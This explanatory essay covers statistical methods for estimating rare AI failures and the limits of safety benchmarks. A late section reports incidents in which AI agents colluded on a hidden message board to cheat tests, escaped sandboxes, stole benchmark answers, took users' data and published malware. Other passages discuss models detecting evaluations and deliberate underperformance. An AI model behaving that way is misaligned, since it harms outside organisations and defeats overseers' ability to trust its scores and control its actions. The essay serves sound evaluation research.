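A reliability score such as pass^k sets a stricter standard for success than accuracy does, but it is still an average over the benchmark's tasks, so it can also hide weak subgroups and severe errors. It covers only short series of runs, because estimating it requires at least k runs of every task. Six successes in six runs don't prove that an agent is reliable, since an agent with only a 90% chance of success on a task will achieve that 53% of the time.

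## Estimating failures too rare for a test set to show

A clean test record limits how often a system can be failing, and the limit is easy to calculate. Suppose a system fails on each use with probability p, independently of its other uses. The chance that n tests contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. If p is so large that this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be a surprise, so statisticians rule out such values with 95% confidence. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

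(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. At that rate, a system used a million times a day would fail 3,000 times a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 1,000 tests cannot show that. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 470,000 tests in total, with no second failure.

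Even a system with a very low failure rate will probably fail if it is used enough. At a rate of one in a million, a million uses produce one failure on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. After seven million uses, that chance is 99.9%.

Measuring a failure rate takes far more tests than putting a bound on it. The standard error of an estimated rate, as a fraction of the rate, is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures. An estimate with a 10% standard error therefore needs about 100 failures, which takes about ten million tests if the failure rate is one in 100,000.

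The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, that the system stays the same, and that somebody recognises every failure.

### Counting crashes

Driving is a useful case because governments already record its failures and the distance people drive. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. If each mile is a test, the rule of three requires 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death, to show that self-driving cars are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the report was published, Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles.

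That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To measure a death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths. Less serious outcomes are more common, so they take fewer miles:

| What the miles have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
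| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A true 20% improvement on human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Most of the miles driven since then have come after release. Google's project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes its crash data. By June 2026, the data covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

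This is almost exactly the distance in the first row of the table, but it would be enough only if there had been no deaths. The national death rate is also a poor comparison for city streets. Waymo acknowledges that it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistical test of fatal crashes, and it combines them with serious injuries in the category "serious injury or worse".

The evidence for that category is strong. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. Because three is a small count, its 95% interval is wide, from 0.6 to 8.8. If we take the human rate as exact, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. For crashes with any injury, the figures imply about 183 for Waymo's cars and 1,024 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. These larger counts give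 a narrower interval of roughly 79% to 85%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, did its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile for Waymo, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, this result is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. Driverless car companies must report even trivial contact, so the researchers had to read the descriptions and judge which crashes a person would have reported. A stricter or looser judgement would change the percentage, but probably not the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less.

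Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, covers cities that get hardly any snow, and combines the miles from every version of the software. More miles of the same kind would not fill these gaps. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer's warning that the technology may look different today than it did when the cars drove many of those miles. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 14 million miles without a serious injury to show that a new version was no worse than the human rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could collect that evidence within weeks, but it would have to put the new version on the road first.

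On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Six days earlier, three of them had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. In a separate incident, one had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were controlling traffic. Waymo had made corrections after similar incidents in May, but its cars kept entering construction zones. The company told Sataua that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. So they would be missing from the crash statistics even if those statistics covered freeways. The three cars at Burlingame made the same mistake at the same closure, so they can't be counted as three independent trials.

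The crash data are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do, but they don't measure the danger that the regulators acted on.

### Sampling where the failures are

Testing a language model is much quicker than driving a car, but collecting ten million answers is still expensive, especially if each one has to be checked. Importance sampling reduces the number needed by drawing samples from a different source, in which failures are common, and then correcting the estimate for the change in source.

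Let p(x) be the probability that a model gives answer x to a certain request, and let q(x) be the probability that an altered version of the model gives the same answer. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The probability that the original model answers harmfully is

P = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The second sum is an average over answers from the altered version, with each harmful answer weighted by p(x)/q(x). With k such answers, the estimate is

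P̂ = (1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered version does so half the time. In 500 answers from the altered version, about 250 are harmful. Their average weight is 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 0.0001, which matches the original model's true rate. A sample of 500 answers from the original model has a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

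The estimate is right on average as long as the altered version can produce every harmful answer that the original can. But if the altered version hardly ever gives one kind of harmful answer that the original does give, most estimates will be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied this method to five fairly small models with safety training, using altered versions that were more likely to answer harmfully. They first used ordinary sampling to see how much a single answer can miss. They gave each model 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around its safety training, and had a second language model judge the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered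 each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

The second figure is like pass@k, with harm in place of success and k equal to 10,000. It is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, though most answers to those requests may still have been harmless. A request with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer on each attempt has a 63% chance of being counted. The two figures also rank models differently. Qwen2.5-7B matched Llama-3.1-8B at 1.6% on single answers but reached only 63.9% after 10,000 attempts.

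Importance sampling used 10 to 20 times fewer samples to produce estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary answers. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Angell and colleagues also used it to measure sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, and it reduced the number of samples most for the rarest behaviour.

A measurement that needed less computation made it possible to test many more requests, so another model reworded 309 of the originals in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to draw a harmful answer. The rewording often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For the original wording of a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of answering harmfully was about one in a million. For the most harmful of the request's 25 rewordings, it was 19%. A precise estimate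 for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model responds when different users word the same request differently.

The same method works on questions. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned school arithmetic problems from GSM8K into templates with changeable names and numbers, producing about 100,000 versions of each problem. "Five nines" is engineers' shorthand for 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. For each question, they took the majority answer from several runs, which removes most random slips and leaves the mistakes a model makes consistently.

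Those mistakes were concentrated on very few inputs. In one template, Jamie juggles some balls, half of them are golf balls, and a certain fraction of the golf balls are blue. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, made 82% of its errors when that fraction was 2/7. On a problem about sugar and water, another model made 86% of its errors when the number for cups of water in the ratio was 1, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily.

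Kim and colleagues find such inputs with the cross-entropy method. They first draw every name and number with equal probability, then note which values appear in the failures and draw those values more often in the next round. After several rounds, most samples come from the region where failures are common, and weights like those above correct the estimate. The reduction in model runs depends on how concentrated the failures are. In the best case the method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling, but for another model and template it needed only about four times fewer.

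On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of questions (about one in 3,900) and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed on 0.0614% (about one in 1,600). Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 2.4 times as often, but a test of 1,000 questions would most likely show no failures for gpt-oss-20b and often none for Qwen2.5-Math-7B either.

Neither model comes near the goal of five nines (99.999% reliability), and most of the failure rates Kim and colleagues measured were between 0.01% and 0.1%. They left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure. The method makes measuring observable failures much more efficient, but a round of sampling that finds no failures gives no information about where to look next.

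### Extrapolating from the worst cases

If no failure has occurred, a tester can still study how close the system came to one. Hydrologists similarly use extreme value theory to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of records. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the same theory to predict, from tests of a few hundred queries, how badly a model would respond to the worst of tens of thousands.

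They first estimated, for every test query, the probability p that the model would respond in a specified harmful way. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but they were not all equally tiny. The researchers converted each into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For the highest scores, extreme value theory suggests that ln S(ψ) is roughly a straight line:

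ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten highest scores. The highest score in a sample of n queries should be near the score that a fraction 1/n of all queries exceed. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives that score as ψ = −(ln n + b) / a, where a is negative.

This means −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.1% chance of a harmful response and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more reductions by a third give about 3.1 and 2.0, so we would expect the worst query in 10,000 to have a chance of about 5% and the worst in 100,000 a chance of about 13%.

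The researchers generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from small samples of them, and compared the forecasts with results from the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the predictions about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some must have been very far off.

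Fitting a curve to all the test queries underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for fitting it to only the ten worst. Most of the queries were nearly harmless, and they were a poor guide to the few dangerous ones.

The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the tests. Jones and colleagues believe the method would extend to billions of queries, since this means continuing the same line only a little further on a logarithmic scale. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, and a sample of 1,000 would probably contain no example of a dangerous type of query that makes up one in 100,000. The ten highest scores would then come from other types of query, which are the wrong ones to extrapolate from. In most of the experiments, the researchers used the probability of one particular harmful sentence as a stand-in for the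 probability of any harmful answer, because it took much less computation to measure. Angell and colleagues point out that importance sampling could replace this stand-in.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Another way to estimate a small probability is to express it as a product of larger ones. If a tenth of prompts produce a long answer, a tenth of those produce a very long one, and a tenth of those produce an extremely long one, the chance of an extremely long answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Each of these fractions is easy to measure if the tester can generate new prompts within each group.

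RareTrap, which Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, introduced in September 2026, works this way. It starts with N random prompts, keeps the share p₀ with the most extreme responses, and makes small changes to those prompts. It keeps a changed prompt only if the response is still at least as extreme as the current threshold. This produces a new set of N prompts, and the process repeats. If the target behaviour appears in n of the N prompts at stage m, the estimate is

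P̂ = p₀^(m−1) × n / N

The method needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose internal workings are secret. Eshra and colleagues applied it to ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked for excessively long answers and, in the open models, for endless repetition, both of which waste computing power. Some estimates took as few as 200 evaluations. However, the method relies on intermediate stages, so the behaviour must come in degrees, as length does, and the method can't be used when answers are only right or wrong.

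Estimating a probability also requires a defined population of prompts, and RareTrap generates an artificial one. It uses a separate model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into strings of tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Using a different model for this step changed the estimates substantially. Few customers are likely to type such strings, and Eshra and colleagues state that their figures are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. They contrast RareTrap with OpenAI's deployment simulation, which tests models on realistic conversations but becomes imprecise when a behaviour is very rare.

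### What can make a tiny estimate wrong

Suppose the test omits a kind of use that makes up 0.1% of real use. The system might fail on all of it, so no number of passed tests can bring the upper bound on the overall failure rate below 0.1%. A developer who wants to claim a rate below one in 100,000 would have to know that the test represents at least 99.999% of real use, or have separate evidence about the rest.

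Errors by an automated judge can be just as damaging. If f is the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags and s is the share of harmful ones that it catches, the measured rate is

sP + f(1 − P)

Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is one in 100,000, and the judge catches all of them but wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. In a million answers, the judge would correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so the measured rate would be about 100 times the true rate. Missed failures distort the rate less. A judge that made no false flags but caught only 80% of harmful answers would give a rate 20% too low.

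Importance sampling does not remove the problem of false flags. In the example with 500 answers, the altered version gives harmless answers about half as often as the original, so each harmless answer has a weight of about 2. Wrongly flagging one of them adds 2/500, or 0.004, to the estimate, which is 40 times the true rate.

False flags could also have inflated the result for Llama-3.1-8B. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail at least once on 63% of requests. But the same judge flagged at least one answer from another model, Olmo-3-7B, on only 17.9% of requests. If it makes mistakes equally often on both models' answers, false flags alone could account for at most 17.9% of requests for Llama. Most of the 74% therefore probably reflects harmful answers. People can also read the flagged answers to remove false flags, which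 is practical for a thousand answers but not for the millions the judge passed.

The way people use a model also changes over time. Jones and colleagues assume that future queries will resemble past ones, but acknowledge that people may use a model in new ways as it improves.

Deliberate misuse breaks the assumption that inputs arrive at random. If one prompt in a million gets a dangerous answer, a million ordinary queries will include it about once. An attacker who finds it can use it every day and publish it. The difficulty of finding such a prompt therefore matters more than its frequency, and contractors' search times, like those in the Redwood experiment, are a better measure of that difficulty. But Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to ever occur in ordinary use, and a search in the wrong place can miss others. An attacker may not need a clever prompt,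 since repeating a plain request thousands of times was often enough with the models Angell and colleagues tested.

All these methods need a rule for recognising a failure. If nobody has defined a certain kind of failure, h(x) is 0 for every example of it, and its estimated probability is zero. Crash counts, for example, left out Waymo's drives into construction closures. People can look for unfamiliar problems by reading ordinary transcripts without a checklist, but the rule of three still limits what they can conclude. If someone reads 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts and finds nothing wrong, this shows only that the problems they would have recognised occur in less than about 0.3% of cases.

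## Benchmark scores as evidence that a system is safe

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 99% of the harmful requests in a safety benchmark, and concludes that the model is safe to release. The score supports that conclusion only if five other things are true:

- The benchmark covers the hazards that matter where people will use the model.
- The failures it counts do comparable harm, so that one number can represent them.
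- A failure rate of 1% is low enough, given how often people will make such requests.
- The score reflects safety and not just general ability.
- The model behaves in use as it did under test.

### Which hazards the tests cover

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, of which 170 (81%) test only for risks that their creators defined beforehand. A typical example sends the model a fixed list of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Another 33 search for new examples of a known kind of risk, and five test for problems well known in other research, such as distribution shift. Only two look for behaviour that nobody had predicted. One of these, LLMArena, has several models interact, which revealed harmful behaviour that its creators had not specified in advance.

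Sixty-eight percent of the benchmarks use single exchanges, so they can't detect a model that manipulates someone over a long conversation. Only 34% state which risks they leave out.

These percentages describe only published benchmarks, because Yu and colleagues collected conference papers and preprints. They also stopped adding benchmarks once further ones showed no new patterns, which works well for finding the kinds of practice that exist but less well for estimating how common each one is.

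Testing for a known hazard is sound as long as the conclusion is about that hazard. A claim that a system is "safe" needs a list of all the important hazards to check the test against. AIR 2024, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues examined closely, uses such a list, compiled from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. The most comprehensive of three earlier schemes covered 71% of its detailed regulatory categories. Nobody can calculate coverage of hazards that no regulation or policy mentions yet. Even when two safety tests are labeled with the same hazard, they often rank models differently.

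### From a failure rate to expected harm

Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those base the levels on earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

A failure rate on harmful requests also says nothing about how often people make such requests. Yu and colleagues therefore multiply the two:

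estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

They took refusal rates from AIR 2024 and the share of each kind of request from WildChat, a collection of about a million real queries to chatbots. For two models from 2024, this gives:

| Category | Share of real queries | Claude 3 Opus: refused | Claude 3 Opus: answered per 100,000 queries | Llama 3 8B: refused | Llama 3 8B: answered per 100,000 queries |
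|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 68.8% | 1,850 | 80.2% | 1,174 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 82.8% | 136 | 79.3% | 164 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 91.0% | 13 | 82.2% | 25 |
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 1 | 90.0% | 5 |

Claude 3 Opus would answer about 14 times as many sexual requests as violent ones, mostly because users make sexual requests more often. Yu and colleagues note that their method preserves the ranking of models. This is true within each category, but the ranking of these two models changes when we add up the four categories. Llama 3 8B would answer fewer harmful requests than Claude 3 Opus (1,368 against 2,000), even though it refuses a smaller share of the whole benchmark (70.9% against 84.4%). These totals are accurate only if models refuse real requests as often as the benchmark's requests in the same category. They also count an erotic story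 and advice on self-harm as equally bad.

To include severity, Yu and colleagues multiply three quantities:

expected harm = benchmark failure rate × prevalence × severity

Their example is a company that runs a chatbot and may have to pay damages when the chatbot infringes copyright. They estimate each factor roughly:

- In a benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo produced infringing answers to about 0.6% of jailbreak attempts.
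- About 0.95% of the queries in WildChat contain a well-known jailbreak pattern.
- The United States has 3,944 new copyright lawsuits a year and about 2 million takedown notices, so about one alleged infringement in 500 reaches a court.
- A thousand daily users who each ask ten questions produce 3.65 million queries a year.
- A typical award of damages is $31,591.

The product is

0.006 × 0.0095 × 0.002 × 3,650,000 × $31,591 ≈ $13,000 a year

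Yu and colleagues round the factors more coarsely and get about $10,000. They offer the figure as an illustration, because several of the factors could easily be wrong. For example, many jailbreaks have nothing to do with copyright, and some people ask for copyrighted text without any jailbreak.

The "typical" award is also the wrong average for calculating an expected loss, which requires the ordinary mean. It comes from averaging the logarithms of 202 awards, which reduces the influence of the largest ones. An award two standard deviations above the typical one, on the logarithmic scale, is about $2.9 million. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution, their ordinary mean is about $400,000, and the company's expected loss is roughly $165,000 a year, 13 times the estimate based on the typical award.

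Even that figure covers only what the company would pay. The same factors imply about 200 infringing answers a year, nearly all of which would cost the company nothing, though they could cost the copyright holders money. With a million daily users instead of a thousand, there would be about 200,000 a year at the same benchmark score.

Roel Dobbe, who studies system safety, has argued that such calculations may not suit AI, because failures come from interactions between people, organisations and software rather than from parts breaking at random. Yu and colleagues reply that the same is true of aircraft and nuclear plants, where engineers use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and then add safety margins. This is a good reason to use the calculation to find out which factors matter most, but it doesn't justify treating the final figure as a forecast.

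### Safety or general ability

More capable models tend to score higher on most tests, including many safety tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how strong this tendency is. It rescaled the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks so that each benchmark had the same mean and variance, then found the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This component accounted for 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it was its capability score.

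They then calculated the Spearman correlation between these capability scores and the models' scores on each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
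| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Matching confidence to accuracy | 0.20 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing despite a jailbreak | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text games | −0.50 |
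| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that about half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. Most tests of bias and resistance to jailbreaks correlated only weakly with capability, but that doesn't show they are good benchmarks, since random scores would also correlate weakly. The low correlations are also uncertain. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.29 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.6.

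Small choices in scoring can change which group a benchmark falls into. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while calibration error on the same questions had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and the average of p(1 − p) over the questions, where p is the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But the second term is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, so the more accurate model gets a lower, and therefore better, Brier score.

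The two halves of BBQ, the test of social stereotypes, show a similar split. Scores had a correlation of 0.77 with capability when the passage contained the answer and −0.37 when it didn't. BBQ includes the first half only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported scores on it as a safety result.

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They largely accept the reply that a safety gain is still real if it comes from greater capability. If a stronger model gives patients fewer false answers, for example, fewer patients come to harm. Because Ren and colleagues expect safety properties that track capability to improve as models do, they advise safety researchers to work on other problems. They object to safetywashing partly because a company that trains a larger model and reports a higher TruthfulQA score has not shown that its safety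 research achieved anything. They are also concerned about total risk, since the more capable models contained more knowledge about biological weapons.

Someone deciding whether to release a model therefore needs to know whether the property itself improved, but not whether the improvement came from safety research. A score can correlate highly with capability when the property really improves, as with the patients, and also when only the score rises, as can happen with BBQ accuracy.

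### Whether models behave the same way under test

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, says safety benchmarks make a "silent assumption" that behaviour under test is a reliable guide to behaviour in use. An engineer can assume this when load-testing a bridge, but a language model's output depends on everything in its prompt, including signs that the prompt belongs to a test.

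*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell evaluations from real use. Each model read 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether its main purpose was to get a useful output or to evaluate a model. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. The AUC, here the chance that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across the models. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models tested (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each did best in their family. These models have since had several successors.

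Some of this success may come from differences between the two collections. The evaluations were mostly short questions, while the real transcripts included more coding sessions. All the judges also found text by Claude models more like real use than text by other models. The study measured what models can tell when asked, which is probably more than they would notice unprompted.

But models may also distinguish tests from real use without being asked to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models examined, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activations, with an AUC above 0.7. Some models also mention in their written reasoning that a prompt seems to be a test. Li and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of the runs of some tests.

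Recognising a test affects a model's score only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is direct evidence that it can. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers strengthened or removed the internal signal associated with being tested, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. A model may behave better because the prompt looks like a test, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* describes benchmark scores as "optimistic upper bounds", but that is right only where recognition improves behaviour. Because recognition can also worsen behaviour, researchers can't correct a score simply by subtracting a few points.

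### Failures that came to light outside a score

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. In both cases, people discovered this by examining what the models had done, not by looking at benchmark results.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI models taking cybersecurity tests set up a secret message board in May and June to exchange ideas for cheating, and eventually got onto the internet. Staff took weeks to notice. Two days after staff cleaned up the system, the models escaped again, and in July they broke into the network of another AI company. That company was Hugging Face, and according to Willison (2026), the aim was to get the solutions to the benchmark. If the theft had succeeded without anyone noticing, it would have raised the score.

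Outsiders found further cases. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding forum. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this, and the public learned of it from independent researchers and Reuters. A few days later, Nolan (2026) reported more such findings in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

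The Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found six in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. It later found a seventh in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In all seven runs, the model's task was to find information hidden on a fictional target's computers. The prompt said that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, despite considerable evidence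 that they were real. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of containing none of them. But when Anthropic built a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The overall rate was probably low because the situation was rare, not because the model usually handled it well. A benchmark without that situation would not have revealed the problem, however many items it had. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audit "did not warn us". The company had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no solution among the permitted targets.

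One could object that these failures reveal little about ordinary use. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the companies largely blamed operational mistakes and tasks that were too difficult or impossible. Anthropic also points out that its models lacked their usual cybersecurity safeguards and had instructions to attack something. It considers such behaviour unlikely when customers use Claude for other work.

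That is a reasonable view of these runs, but a configuration mistake doesn't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 incidents from public documents, and METR believes most of them happened in real use. The list proves that these failures occur, but not how often, because nobody knows how many uses went well.

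### Benchmarks in law

Regulators have begun to rely on benchmarks too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes how the European Union's AI Act uses them. Under Article 15, benchmarks help to set out what the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity mean in practice for high-risk systems. Under Article 51 and Annex XIII, they help to decide which general-purpose models have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore pose a systemic risk. Early drafts of the Act's code of practice also list benchmarks among the ways providers of such models can assess risks.

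A high score helps a high-risk system meet its requirements, but it can bring a general-purpose model under stricter rules. The inference is simpler in the second case. A model that solves hard problems that weren't in its training data can solve at least those problems, whereas a system that passes a robustness test may still fail on cases that the test left out. However, a low capability score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can deliberately make a model underperform, which is known as sandbagging.

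Eriksson and colleagues, who work for the European Commission's research service, reviewed about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks. They conclude that benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the models they test. The review is a good catalogue of what can go wrong, but because the publications were selected for being critical, it doesn't show what share of benchmarks has each fault.

### Rating the benchmarks themselves

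BenchRisk is an attempt to provide some of that scrutiny. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, studied 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision, along with 196 precautions against them. They rate each benchmark on comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity (how well its scores stay useful over time).

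Each possible failure starts with a severity s between 0 and 1 and a likelihood of 1. A precaution removes a fraction of the severity, the likelihood or both, and the benchmark earns the difference:

points = s − (remaining severity × remaining likelihood)

For example, developers might run a benchmark as often as they like and tune their systems to it. This failure has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, restricts such testing, which reduces the failure's likelihood by 70%. It therefore gets 0.8 − (0.8 × 0.3), or 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, has no such restriction and gets no points for this failure.

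On BenchRisk's scale from 0 to 100, AILuminate had the highest average, at 74. TruthfulQA, ETHICS and BBQ averaged between 37 and 49, and all three scored 0 for longevity. McGregor and colleagues attribute low longevity scores mainly to the academic practice of publishing test data, which lets other researchers repeat a study but also lets developers train on the answers. BenchRisk lists each benchmark's lowest score next to its average, so readers can see BBQ's 0 as well as its average of 49. Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks had no precaution against defining a task too broadly for the benchmark to cover properly.

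These ratings are partly subjective, because experts estimated the severities and the effects of precautions. When five reviewers rated BBQ independently, they agreed only moderately. BenchRisk discloses that some of its authors also helped create AILuminate and BBQ. A high rating means that a benchmark's creators took many sensible precautions, but nobody has yet shown that benchmarks with higher ratings predict harm better.

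### What safety scores do well

Safety scores are much better for comparing models than for certifying one as safe. Suppose a model refuses 98% of 500 harmful requests, but only 90% after an update. Even if we treat the two runs as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, so the update almost certainly made something worse. The developer can read the newly failed items to find out what. More failures on a known hazard are bad news even though the benchmark omits other hazards and its requests are rarer in real use.

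Anthropic used results from its simulation of the Mythos 5 incident as evidence of safety. In the simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. A gap that large is good evidence that the newer models behave better in this simulation.

The result is weaker evidence about real systems. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the results generalise. If newer models are better at recognising tests, a lower failure rate may partly reflect that recognition, which makes versions harder to compare. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that developers publish a measure of how recognisable a test is alongside its safety score. Anthropic has made the scenario a standard part of its pre-release testing,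 so it should notice if a later model returns to a rate of 80%.

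## What happens to a score when developers optimise for it

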